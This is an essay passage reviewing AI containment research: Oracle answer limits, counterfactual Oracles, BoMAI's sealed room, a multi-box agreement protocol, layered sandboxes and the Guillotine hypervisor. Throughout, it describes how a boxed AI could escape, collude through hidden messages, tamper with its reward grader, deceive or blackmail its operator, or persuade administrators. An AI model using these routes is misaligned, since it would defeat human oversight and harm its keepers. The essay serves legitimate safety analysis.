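Another reader replied that someone with bad intentions might ask for a program for taking over the world. Such a person could tell the Oracle what they want and then request the program one bit at a time. A program of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so at twenty questions a day this would take 400 days. The restriction on answers would slow the person down and make the attempt conspicuous, but only reviewing the questions or capping their number would stop it. This version of the argument is sound, though it concerns a person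 who misuses an Oracle, not an Oracle that manipulates its keepers.

The sketch is more worrying without the secret code, because each answer may settle a real decision and the effects of those decisions combine. Twenty yes/no answers select one of 1,048,576 possible courses of events. An outcome that coin flips would produce once in a million times could become almost certain if the AI chose the answers. The cap on answers therefore limits the AI's influence fairly tightly for one question but hardly at all after twenty.

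To use all of that influence, the AI would have to foresee how people will react to each answer, what they will ask next, and what accidents will happen, possibly over many years. The sketch assumes this foresight without arguing for it. It also assumes that some sequence of permitted answers leads to the AI's goal, which may be false if every question concerns, say, the flow of water through pipes. So the argument shows that keepers who count the options in each answer should also count the answers, but it does not show that a yes/no Oracle will steer events.

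Keepers can make steering harder by writing all the questions in advance, so that no answer affects the next question. They can also avoid showing any reaction and reset the Oracle each time. With the questions fixed, however, they can't follow up on what they learn, as researchers usually do.

In a more formal treatment, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case: the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, prefers escape to everything else, and has at least one possible output that would eventually lead to its release. Their low-bandwidth design restricts it to a list *L* of allowed answers that contains no such output. One way to construct the list is to estimate *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allow only shorter messages.

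The safety of the design then depends on the estimate, and *K* probably varies from reader to reader. *An AI-in-a-box success model* points out that an AI that knows more about a particular person can tailor its message more closely to them, while a message that would persuade people in general is likely to be longer. This is another reason to withhold personal details about the operators from the AI, although *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers limits on input less useful than limits on output, because the questions reveal so much.

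Even if *K* is correct, combined messages may be unsafe. Suppose the keepers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half comes from a safe list, but the combined message comes from a list of 1,024 that nobody has judged safe. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's notation, the safety of *L* does not imply the safety of *L* × *L*, the set of all pairs. The two Oracles could collude, each supplying half of a dangerous message. A single Oracle that cares about later questions could send the two halves in answer to successive questions, so the design also needs a reward that depends only on the current answer.

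Their solution is to check the first half, reward and shut down the first Oracle, and only then start the second. This works when half an answer can be checked on its own. Suppose chemists want to know which of 1,024 compounds binds to a certain protein. The first five bits narrow the field to 32 compounds, and the chemists can test all 32 to find out whether the right one is among them. If it is, they have avoided up to 992 tests and do not need the second Oracle. Other questions are harder to split. Half of an answer about economic policy, for example, may mean nothing without the other half.

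### Whether safe questions are worth asking

Yampolskiy argues that a dangerous AI can save time even on questions people could answer themselves. Suppose exactly one of the two cancer cures works, and each takes three years to test. A scientist who picks at random is equally likely to need three years or six to find it, an average of 4.5. Correct advice from the AI reduces this to three. The benefit grows with the number of candidates. If only one of sixteen works, testing them one after another takes 25.5 years on average, and a correct four-bit answer still reduces this to three.

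This reply seems right as far as it goes, but the more work the Oracle saves, the less plausible it is that people could have managed without it. With 1,024 candidates, the search could take about 3,000 years. People could complete it in principle, but no one would, so they could not realistically check the Oracle's advice by doing the work themselves. Such a question meets Yampolskiy's definition of safe in name only, and the questions that meet it comfortably save people only a moderate amount of work.

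Yampolskiy also says that the AI's help would only speed up progress and "in no way change the outcome". Even in his own example, this is true only if "the outcome" means that a cure exists. Scientists who have found a working cure may never test the other candidate, which might have had milder side effects or led to a different medicine.

Many valuable questions, such as "How do we cure cancer?", don't come with a short list of answers. Somebody has to think of the candidate cures before the AI can choose between them, and that is often the hardest part of the research. The keepers could break the question into hundreds of smaller ones about proteins, doses and trial designs, but each would require another answer. Two hundred yes/no answers carry 200 bits, twice as many as the ten probabilities that could hold a 100-letter message. Breaking up a hard question therefore restores much of the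 bandwidth that the design removed.

Some questions also remain dangerous however short the answer is. If a group has two designs for a weapon and asks which will work, a truthful one-bit reply helps it build the weapon, without any manipulation or hidden message. Reviewers could refuse such a question, but the purpose of advice is not always so clear. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* asks whom an AI should favor if its advice to an apparent defender would also enable the defender to sabotage the attacker, a choice that does not depend on the length of the reply.

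Limits on an Oracle's answers may also be hard to maintain. A contributor to the online discussion *What's the problem with oracular AIs* notes that an Oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "not sure" is safer but less useful, and that people want useful tools. Each good answer gives the keepers more reason to trust the Oracle and to allow it a probability instead of a "yes", and later a sentence of explanation. The Oracle could therefore gain a wider channel without smuggling anything out, by answering every question correctly and waiting for its keepers to relax the limit.

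## Removing the motive to slant answers

Keepers who want more than a few bits from an AI need some other protection against manipulation. Several designs try to ensure that the AI gains nothing by influencing its readers. They combine a container with a reward rule. The reward is a number the AI is built to maximize, and the rule sets when the AI receives it and for what.

In Toby Ord's design, the Oracle's keepers reset it after every answer, which partly removes its motive to slant answers. If the Oracle cares only about what happens to the copy now running, it has no reason to work toward anything after the reset.

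But a reset erases only memories, and the Oracle's goals are part of the program that the keepers restore. An Oracle might, for example, want as many copies of itself as possible to be running in ten years. The copy that answers today's question will not see the result, but it can still prefer the answer that makes its keepers most likely to buy more computers, and tomorrow's copy will have the same preference.

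Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require an *episodic* reward. An episode runs from the question to the reward, and the Oracle must be designed to maximize only the current episode's reward. If somebody reads the answer before the Oracle receives its reward, the Oracle could still earn that reward with a self-fulfilling forecast.

### The counterfactual Oracle

Keepers could remove the motive completely by switching the Oracle off before they read anything and never rewarding it. It would then have no reason to manipulate them, but also no reason to answer correctly. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual Oracle gets around this by earning rewards only for answers that nobody reads:

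1. The keepers ask about something they will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The Oracle gives its answer to a sealed system, where no person can see it.
3. A random event, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, decides whether the answer stays hidden. It has a small probability.
4. If there is no erasure, the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do the keepers read the answer.
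5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true figure, scores the answer against it and gives the Oracle that score as its reward.

The Oracle's expected reward is

P(hidden) × (expected score if the answer is hidden) + P(read) × 0.

The second term is always zero, so if the Oracle can't change P(hidden), it does best by giving the answer that would score highest if nobody read it.

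Suppose a health ministry asks an Oracle how many people will go into hospital with flu next winter, and hides one answer in a hundred. The Oracle assigns a 60% chance to 4,000 admissions and a 40% chance to 9,000 if nobody sees a forecast, which averages 6,000. The ministry scores a hidden answer at 100 minus the square of its error in thousands of admissions.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected score if hidden | Expected reward |
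|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 6,000 | 6 | 94 | 0.94 |
| 9,000 | 15 | 85 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 1,942 | −1,842 | −18.42 |

A forecast of 50,000 might frighten the ministry into giving the Oracle control of its hospitals, but the Oracle would gain nothing from this because its reward is zero whenever anybody reads the forecast. The honest average of 6,000 has the highest expected reward because the squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning the expected score is highest when the answer equals the expected value of the quantity.

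The forecast may look wrong to the ministry, because if people read it and get vaccinated, perhaps only 3,000 of them will go into hospital. The Oracle predicted the winter that would have followed if nobody had seen its forecast. That is useful for deciding whether to offer the vaccine, but less useful for planning how many hospital beds will be needed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap with a small neural network that learned to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to zero. If the public saw them, each company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of its forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the public saw a forecast of 6. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

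If the keepers had instead rewarded the Oracle for the accuracy of its published forecasts, its best forecast for the same company would have been 10.5, because publishing that figure would have raised the profit to 10.5. The Oracle would have had a perfect record, but its forecast would have caused much of the profit.

### When the reward rule fails

The random event has to be beyond the Oracle's influence, because the Oracle has a reason to interfere with it whether it is scored by rewards or by penalties. In the flu example, an Oracle that could make erasure certain would raise its expected reward from 0.94 to 94. If it were scored only by penalties, such as minus the squared error, it would do best by making sure every answer was read, since it would then score zero instead of receiving a penalty.

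The Oracle must also be unable to predict whether the ministry will hide its answer. If it could tell that the ministry would never hide an answer during an epidemic, its answers at those times would not affect its reward, and it would have no reason to be honest. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, quotes a remedy from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who suggests making the random choice only after the Oracle has answered.

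Only some questions fit the design, because the keepers must be able to score the answer without reading it. "Will this treatment work?" gets a useful reply only if they test the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. In *Contest* (2019), a forum post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an Oracle, Armstrong explains how to get advice on which of a million research projects to fund. The keepers first commit to funding two randomly chosen teams if the answer is hidden, and to comparing their work after a year. They then ask the Oracle which team would most consistently beat the others.

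When an answer is hidden, the keepers must also not ask a second Oracle the same question. The first Oracle could foresee them doing so, and its best answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second Oracle's forecast. The same problem can arise even if no one breaks this rule. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that several investment firms might each build a counterfactual Oracle. When one firm's answer is hidden, the others' answers still move the market, so the Oracles could learn from one another to make manipulative predictions.

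The design allows answers of any length, a great advantage over a short fixed list. One entrant in the contest suggested using it to receive messages from the future. The keepers promise that if the Oracle's answer is hidden, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. They ask the Oracle to predict that message. The entrant then noticed that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message itself, and an Oracle with no bad intentions would deliver it. A chain of such messages could reach back more than a week. The contestants' partial remedy was to stop using Oracles for a week whenever a one-week forecast is erased. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI could still write a single week's message.

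Erasing answers only rarely also means that the Oracle loses little reward by slanting them. Raising the flu forecast from 6,000 to 7,000 adds 1 to the expected squared error, but lowers the Oracle's expected reward by only 0.01. An Oracle that cares only about this reward still won't raise the forecast. But one that also cares very slightly about what readers do can influence them in the 99 cases out of 100 when they see the answer, and would raise the forecast if it valued the effect at a little over a hundredth of a point. Hiding half the answers would make the expected loss of reward fifty times as large, but the ministry would lose half its forecasts.

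The design therefore depends on whether the Oracle wants exactly the reward its designers had in mind. In a discussion of his *oracle paper*, a reader asked Armstrong whether he was "just assuming that the AI will play nice". He replied that the keepers give the Oracle its reward function, so they can make that function episodic and, if necessary, train the Oracle in episodes. This is a good answer for an AI whose designers write down its goal. Training, however, adjusts a network until it scores well, and networks with different goals can earn the same score.

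Dai describes two such networks. One tries to match its answer to the true figure, and the other tries to make the grading computer report a match. They behave identically until the second gets a chance to tamper with the grader. Even the first might try to change the true figure to match its answer. The keepers need an Oracle that acts as though it had no influence on the outcome, even when it does, which Dai calls "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Dai at first thought that a simple comparison inside a protected system would rule out tampering, but began to doubt this after a reader objected that the grader is itself a physical machine.

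An Oracle might also come to care about later episodes. One commenter imagined a training method that scrambles a network whenever it fails a task and leaves it alone when it succeeds. The networks that survive longest would be those that succeed in every future episode, perhaps by arranging to get easy questions. Ordinary training adjusts a network according to its results one episode at a time and does not directly select for concern about later episodes. Another commenter thought such concern might still emerge if it is simpler to learn than indifference to everything after an artificial cutoff.

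### Rewarding answers that people read

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle, which picks from a short list of safe answers, suits questions that nobody can score in secret. The keepers act on its choice and then reward it according to what happens. For instance, they might list eleven companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. The reward is

(number of companies − final rank) / (number of companies − 1),

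so the Oracle earns 1 if its choice comes first, 0.5 if it comes sixth and 0 if it comes last.

This Oracle still has a motive to influence readers because they see its answer before it receives the reward. The short list of permitted answers therefore has to protect them. But people can judge the answers by standards they could never program. They may not even have to explain those standards, because a sufficiently intelligent Oracle could work out from the list what its keepers want.

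### An AI locked in with its operator

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design in which a person reads and rewards the AI's messages but can't act on them outside until the reward is final. The AI, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI displays a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. This repeats for a fixed number of steps unless the operator presses a button to leave. If the operator does, BoMAI automatically receives zero for every remaining step before the door opens.

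BoMAI tries to maximize its total reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the total is fixed, so seizing power outside would not increase its reward. The design also allows a conversation and lets a person judge an argument or a research plan that no automatic system could score.

Cohen and colleagues found a gap in their own reasoning. BoMAI learns how its rewards arise by weighing many *world-models*, which are hypotheses about what it will observe and what reward it will get after each action. In one model, the reward is the number the operator types, while in another it is the number the computer's memory ends up holding. Both make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so BoMAI can't tell from experience which is right. But an AI that plans by the second model has a reason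 to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later alters the memory.

BoMAI penalizes memory use so that it will favor the safer model. Each world-model gets limited working memory for predicting what happens during an episode and unlimited memory for the time between episodes. A model that needs *ℓ* cells of memory during an episode starts with a weight proportional to *β* to the power *ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. With *β* at one half, twenty extra cells reduce a model's starting weight by a factor of about a million. A model in which outside events affect the current reward should need more memory, because it has to track those events during the episode, while a model of the room alone can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

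Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events caused by the AI's actions in that episode. BoMAI plans with the world-model it considers most probable. Their safety theorem shows that the probability that this model is benign in every episode after some point approaches 1 as *β* approaches zero. Another theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some of the early episodes.

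The safety theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model (the Space Requirements Assumption). For evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at programs from a public leaderboard that had learned to control simulated vehicles, robots and other simple systems. For each of ten tasks, they took the most compact neural network among the programs that scored above the median and compared its width with the number of variables describing the task. Tasks with more variables generally had wider networks, ranging from a width of 8 for a pendulum with 3 variables to 1,600 for a two-legged walker with 24.

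This support is weak, and Cohen and colleagues offer it only to show that the assumption is testable. An easier version of the same walker, also with 24 variables, needed a network width of only 400, so difficulty matters as well as size. The networks also chose actions instead of predicting the world. A more relevant comparison would be between an environment and a larger one that contains it, as the outside world contains the room, but Cohen and colleagues had found no such data.

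### What happens before the limit

The theorem guarantees that BoMAI becomes benign after some episode but does not specify which one. The memory penalty may also delay that point. A smaller *β* makes the dangerous models more likely to drop out, but it also gives crude models a larger initial advantage over the true one, so BoMAI may need more experience to learn an accurate model.

Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons to expect BoMAI to be safe in the meantime. It should learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, and a human mentor could teach it this before it acts on its own. It never observes the outside world directly, so it should take much longer to learn enough to form an elaborate plan there.

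In the forum thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen offered prizes for objections to an earlier version of the proof. Christiano argued that the theorem was weaker than the intuition behind it. A false model loses probability whenever it leads BoMAI to expect something that doesn't happen, so BoMAI can act on such a model only a finite number of times. A result about the limit would therefore hold even without special treatment of memory. But one of a finite number of attempts to corrupt the computer could still succeed, with disastrous results.

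Cohen replied that the proof was meant to rule out dangerous models without BoMAI having to try them. He suggested letting the human mentor choose all the actions for a long first stretch of episodes, but conceded that BoMAI might not be benign for a period afterward. He could not think of a plausible and dangerous model for that period, but he gave little weight to this failure because he had taken months to notice the problem with the computer's memory. The published version replaced the earlier scheme for weighting models, and two of its assumptions, with the memory penalty. This removed some objections but not the one about early behavior.

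BoMAI is also far from buildable. Its hypotheses must include the true world, which in practice means simulating the entire world and a great many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope designers of practical systems can borrow the sealed room and the short horizon, but an approximation would need its own safety argument.

### Inside the sealed room

Even if BoMAI has no incentive to affect the outside world, it has an incentive to influence the operator who types its reward. In the same thread, Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is "yes", BoMAI will answer "no", because an operator who hears "yes" will leave and BoMAI will earn no reward for the rest of the episode. Cohen accepted that the system can only learn to give answers that sound plausible to the operator.

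Cohen and colleagues regard such deception as a fault that people can correct by trial and error, since BoMAI isn't trying to take over. If a proposal turns out to be flawed, a team of operators can take the next one in and ask BoMAI for the best argument against it, which makes them better judges. This seems reasonable for mistakes that people can survive. But BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world. Without intending harm, it might recommend a drug that looks excellent during the episode and causes cancer twenty years later, and it would have no reason to mention the cancer.

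Cohen and colleagues worry more about blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that BoMAI can carry out a threat only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That works if the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat. An operator who has to resume a normal life, or who has already accepted some harmful advice, may find it hard to do nothing.

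In the sealed room, the operator sits in a glass box inside two nested concrete boxes, with one near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete boxes. The outer concrete box has a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The computer is built into the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but not reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If sensors detect a rise in pressure in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, including the operator. Blocking one particular beam ends the episode, disarms the explosives and lets the air in so that the doors can open.

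Cohen and colleagues think a large company could afford this, and rate the danger to the operator as much lower than a coal miner's. The hardest leak to stop is vibration through the solid support that holds up the glass box. They would damp the vibration and then mask what remains with random noise. They also consider neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, but a person blocks only about one every few years, too few to send a message. Their argument that the room is sealed assumes that information can travel only by waves in matter, pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves. This list is far more systematic than Lampson's examples from 1973, but information could still leak through any channel it omits.

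### Asking several AIs that cannot confer

Keepers can also discourage slanted answers by asking several isolated AIs the same question and rewarding them for agreeing. Each AI then has to guess what the others will say. If there are many possible lies and only one truth, the truth is the natural guess. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) illustrates this with students who blame a flat tire for missing an exam. The professor separates them and asks which tire it was. If two students are lying and each picks a tire at random, their answers match only one time in four.

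People do not pick at random, however, and neither would a superintelligence. Each student might name the front right tire because it seems to be the answer the other is most likely to give. AIs could likewise all choose a round number, a mistake they learned from the same textbooks, or the answer their keepers plainly hope to hear. The most worrying possibility is that they choose an answer that serves a shared interest. If the keepers ask five AIs whether a container is ready to be opened, and all five want to get out, each can work out that the other four would gain from a "yes".

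Negozio's multi-box protocol bases its system of supervision on such agreement. It keeps many very different superintelligences in separate boxes, and no person talks to them or judges their work. They can communicate only by adding items to a shared record. An AI may submit a proof that it is aligned, meaning roughly that it has good values, and outside monitors attach a description of its current hardware and software. An AI may also ask to modify itself, or report a hidden message in another AI's submission. The other AIs evaluate each item without seeing one another's evaluations.

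A program then looks for the *consistent group*, the largest set of AIs in which every pair agrees more often than some threshold. The protocol treats this group's majority verdict as the truth. AIs gain reputation by matching the verdict and lose it by departing from it. An AI goes free when it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation AIs have accepted its proof. The remaining AIs stay in the process, because if AIs expected to be terminated after the first release, each would have a reason to gamble on escape.

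The protocol comes with a theorem that the honest AIs will form the consistent group. If at least two of ten AIs are honest, and honest AIs err 5% of the time, the theorem's formula gives at least a 99.6% chance of identifying the honest group after 500 evaluations. But the theorem assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees at random, exactly half the time. Dishonest AIs that accept every proof would agree 100% of the time, while honest ones with a 5% error rate would agree about 90% of the time. If these dishonest AIs outnumbered the honest ones, the program would choose them as the consistent group, and they would decide which AIs go free.

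Negozio replies to a similar worry that there are infinitely many false definitions of "aligned", so the AIs could not coordinate on one. This makes elaborate lies somewhat less likely, but it does little to rule out the AIs simply accepting every proof.

AIs could also collude through hidden messages. The protocol terminates any AI caught sending them and gives a very large reputation reward to whoever reports it. Negozio argues that a message nobody detects is harmless because nobody has received it, but an accomplice could notice the message and say nothing. Whether the reward is enough to make the accomplice report it depends on what the two could gain by colluding.

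Negozio specifies no physical box and leaves the problem of leaks through heat, sound and radio waves to others. He concedes that running more boxes raises the chance that at least one AI escapes. If each box independently had a 1% chance of failing, ten boxes would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one escape. He suggests running several separate groups and releasing no AI until a candidate from each group has checked the others' records, so that a single aligned candidate could stop a bad release. Five groups of ten boxes would raise the chance of an escape to about 39%.

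## Isolating the computation with software, hardware and encryption

Answer limits and reward rules both assume that the AI cannot take over the computer it runs on. An AI that could do so might print whatever it liked, or write its own reward into memory. *The AGI Containment Problem* sets six requirements for a container that would prevent this:

1. It blocks unintended input and output. Besides the internet, this covers radio interference, deleted files left on a disk, and anything the AI could store in one test and find in the next.
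2. It protects log files and debugging information, so that a programmer who inspects the AI sees the computation that took place and not what the AI would like to show.
3. It supports reliable checks that shut the AI down if something goes wrong. The AI can neither remove these checks nor study them in detail.
4. It makes every run reproducible. The same inputs and the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, must lead to the same behavior.
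5. It allows a secure reset, which returns the hardware to its original state after a test. The AI must never be able to rewrite firmware, the software built into hardware devices.
6. It isolates tests from one another, so that two experiments on the same hardware cannot exchange information.

Reproducibility matters because researchers who notice strange behavior will want to rerun the test with extra instruments attached. If the AI could draw fresh randomness from its hardware, for example from which of two processes finishes first, it might behave differently the second time, and nobody could tell whether the instruments had caused the change.

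No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. A container should also be able to hold an AGI much more intelligent than its makers expected, because the tests that would reveal its intelligence take place inside the container.

The paper's Super Mario AGI works its way from the game onto a real server only to get a higher score. The game stores the score in four bytes and can record at most 2,147,483,647. An AGI that had learned to run its own code inside the game could write in that number. But the program that reads out the score may copy it into a format that can hold a far larger number, which the AGI could write in if it took over that program. Each step out of the container can raise the reward by many orders of magnitude, so training meant to teach good play would also teach the AGI to escape.

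An AGI could also escape through flaws in its own software. If one component mishandles certain inputs from another, the AGI could end up running arbitrary code just by thinking a particular thought.

### Barriers from the programming language outward

The innermost barrier is the programming language. A program that contains no instructions for using a network should be unable to use one. In languages such as C++, however, common mistakes in handling memory can let an attacker run code the programmer never wrote. Languages such as Rust and Haskell rule out most of these mistakes, but programs in them usually call libraries written in less safe languages. Faults in the chips can undermine even a flawless program. In one such fault, Rowhammer, heavy use of some memory cells changes the contents of their neighbors, and researchers have triggered it from JavaScript, the language that web pages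 use.

The next barrier is an operating-system sandbox, such as seccomp on Linux or Capsicum on FreeBSD. The program declares which files and services it needs, and the operating system blocks access to everything else. An AI that broke out of its programming language still couldn't access most of the computer. But the sandbox is only as secure as the operating system that enforces it. When Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy searched a public database of software vulnerabilities, they found that people were still discovering holes in such sandboxes.

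A virtual machine gives the AI an imitation computer with its own operating system. If the AI takes over that system, it still does not control the real hardware and cannot rewrite the firmware. But hypervisors, which separate the virtual machine from the hardware, also have bugs that let a program inside reach the real machine. *The AGI Containment Problem* cites two examples from 2015 alone.

Virtual machines normally let the AI's instructions run directly on the processor. Instruction-level emulation instead has another program carry out each instruction, so the keepers can examine it before it takes effect. Analysts use this method to study malicious software. It keeps the AI further from the physical processor than a virtual machine does, but Babcock and colleagues warn that it imposes heavy computational overhead. Slowing the AI would also make tests take longer.

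The outermost barrier is the air gap, which keeps the AI off the internet even if every software barrier fails. It is harder to maintain than it sounds. Developers may connect a machine to get around a technical problem, and an AI could vary its computation so that the hardware emits a readable radio signal. Shielding against such signals exists, but it is used mainly by militaries.

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues surveyed software barriers and found that critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in the previous two years in every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at. The rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. They thought people could probably fix all the flaws that people are able to find, but saw no reason to believe that any of these products would ever contain a smarter-than-human intelligence. The number of known flaws is an imperfect measure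 of security because it rises when more people look, and a product with no known flaws may just be one that few people have examined.

Graphics processors pose a problem that most of these tools were not designed to handle. AI systems do most of their computing on them, so a container without them would be nearly useless. But graphics processors have very complex firmware, share memory with the host computer and lack the protections of ordinary processors. The driver, the program that operates them, also needs low-level access to the hardware. Giving an AI access to a graphics processor from inside a virtual machine therefore gives it a possible way out. Babcock and colleagues suggest checking and limiting the commands the AI may send to the driver, but say they are not sure how best to deal with the risk.

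Large AIs also run on many connected machines. Each machine would need its own trusted program to police the AI running there, and none of the existing tools was designed for this arrangement.

### What several layers add up to

Every layer has flaws, so designers nest several of them, an approach called defense in depth. The AI can attack an outer layer only after breaking through those inside it. Babcock and colleagues recommend layers of different kinds, because two sandboxes that work the same way tend to share weaknesses.

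Suppose a container has four layers, each with a 10% chance of failing during a test. If the failures are independent, all four fail with probability 0.1 to the power 4, or once in 10,000 tests. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a flaw in the processor beneath every layer, defeats all of them together. If *c* is the chance of the shared cause, *p* the chance that a layer otherwise fails and *n* the number of layers, the chance that the container fails is

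*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ.

| Layers | Chance that each fails by itself | Chance of a shared cause | Chance that the container fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 10% | 5% | 5.01% |
| 8 | 10% | 5% | 5.00% |
| 4 | 10% | 1% | 1.01% |

With a 5% chance of a shared cause of failure, the four-layer container is about 500 times as likely to fail as it would be if its layers failed independently. Adding four more layers would barely reduce that risk, while halving the chance of the shared cause would nearly halve it.

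It is reasonable to assume that layers fail independently in accidents, such as a loose cable or a mistyped sandbox rule, but not under attack, because the skill that defeats one layer usually helps against the next. If 1,000 attackers try each layer separately, each layer stops 900 of them, and the same 100 experts get through every time, then four layers stop no more attackers than one. A superintelligence should be good at finding flaws in sandboxes, hypervisors and firmware alike, so its ability is a shared cause of failure across the layers.

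Recent results with real models support this. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers using Anthropic's Claude models found new flaws in macOS, in the Rust compiler and in the Linux component that checks small programs before they run inside the operating system's core. They also found one in Caliptra, a root of trust, which is the part of a chip that verifies other software before letting it run. The flaws were therefore in different layers, built by different teams. On a benchmark of 21 older bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one, Claude Opus 4.5 five and Claude Mythos 5.2 fifteen, although the later models may have remembered some from their training. AI models have already broken into outside systems by accident, as when OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer,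 2026). Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, but they have to find all the flaws that matter, because the ones they miss may be enough for an attacker to get out.

Readers of Paul Christiano's 2010 post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* had a similar argument about programs that check an AI's output. One proposed using two checkers that share no code, reasoning that if each had a 50% chance of containing a flaw the AI could exploit, the AI would have only a 25% chance of fooling both. Another replied that nobody could be confident, even in principle, that two checkers were different enough to justify multiplying the probabilities. The first reader's better argument was that if both checkers receive the same message but expect different programming languages, a message that takes over one may crash the other and expose the AI.

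Layers also protect better when the keepers notice failed attacks. Suppose each attempt on a layer succeeds 10% of the time. An AI that keeps its progress after a failure needs ten attempts per layer on average, or 40 to get through four. If every failure sends it back to the first layer, it needs about 11,000. Babcock and colleagues make this point in general terms when they recommend intrusion detection, which penalizes failed attempts and keeps an AI from accumulating progress. The benefit disappears if the AI gets through each layer on its first try, or studies the layers without interacting with them.

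### Guillotine

The layers of an ordinary container, such as the hypervisor, usually share a processor with the AI. The processor keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, and it predicts upcoming instructions from past ones. The hypervisor and the AI both leave traces in the caches and in the records used for prediction, so the AI could learn something about the hypervisor by timing its own operations. This leak is a modern version of Lampson's covert channel.

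*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes new chips that remove most of this sharing. Some processor cores run only the model and others run only the hypervisor. Each group has its own caches and main memory, and no wire connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. Connections in the other direction let the hypervisor pause a model core, read and change its memory, erase its caches or switch it off.

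The model reaches everything else, including networks, disks and graphics processors, through controlled channels called ports:

1. The model writes a request into a small region of memory that it shares with the hypervisor, and signals a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor examines the request.
3. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor operates the device itself.
4. It puts the result in the shared region and signals the model.

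This design never lets the model command the graphics processor. The hypervisor must therefore inspect traffic to the devices that do most of the model's computation, and Mickens and colleagues give no measurements of the delay this adds. The model and the hypervisor also still share the request region, and the time the hypervisor takes to answer might reveal how it handles different requests.

The hypervisor also locks the model's memory so it cannot add or alter executable code. This is meant to stop an AI from rewriting itself to become more capable. But an AI agent can still change its behavior without changing any code, by writing itself better instructions in ordinary text.

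Guillotine has six isolation levels:

| Level | What changes |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal rules |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts the ports or records more of what passes through them |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that the keepers can examine it |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery unplugs the network and power cables |
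| Decapitation | Machinery damages the cables, so workers must replace them before a restart |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation |

A control console, with dedicated wiring to the hypervisor cores, moves the system between levels. The console and the cores exchange regular signals, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. An AI that crashed the hypervisor would therefore shut itself down instead of escaping. The hypervisor can trigger a move to a stricter level but never to a looser one.

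Seven administrators control the console. Five must agree to loosen the isolation, but only three to tighten it. An AI that wanted more freedom would have to win over five administrators. It would also need five to prevent a shutdown, since any three of the others could order one. The tradeoff is that three mistaken or malicious administrators could needlessly destroy an expensive data center.

If the AI had an independent 10% chance of convincing each administrator, it would convince at least five of the seven about once in 5,700 cases. As with the four layers, independence is doubtful, because seven people who read the same persuasive report from the AI may all change their minds for the same reason.

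Guillotine depends on its chips, hypervisor and physical switches all working as designed, and Mickens and colleagues rely on the law to make developers use the system. Before loading a model, the console checks electronically that the Guillotine hardware and software are genuine. The Caliptra flaw, which could have let a root of trust run unverified firmware, shows how such a check can fail.

The largest gap is the misbehavior detector, which is meant to identify when the model has become dangerous. Mickens and colleagues leave its workings open but sketch some candidates. One kind looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity and interrupts or alters them. Another screens only the model's inputs and outputs. Guillotine gives either kind excellent access to what it monitors, but the detector must still interpret what it finds. The paper justifies the design by arguing that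 large models are opaque, that methods for interpreting them are fragile, and that models can fake good behavior during training. A detector would have to overcome these same difficulties. If it fails to flag a persuasive but harmful answer, the answer leaves through an approved port at the standard level, even when all the separate hardware works perfectly.

### Proving that the hypervisor is correct

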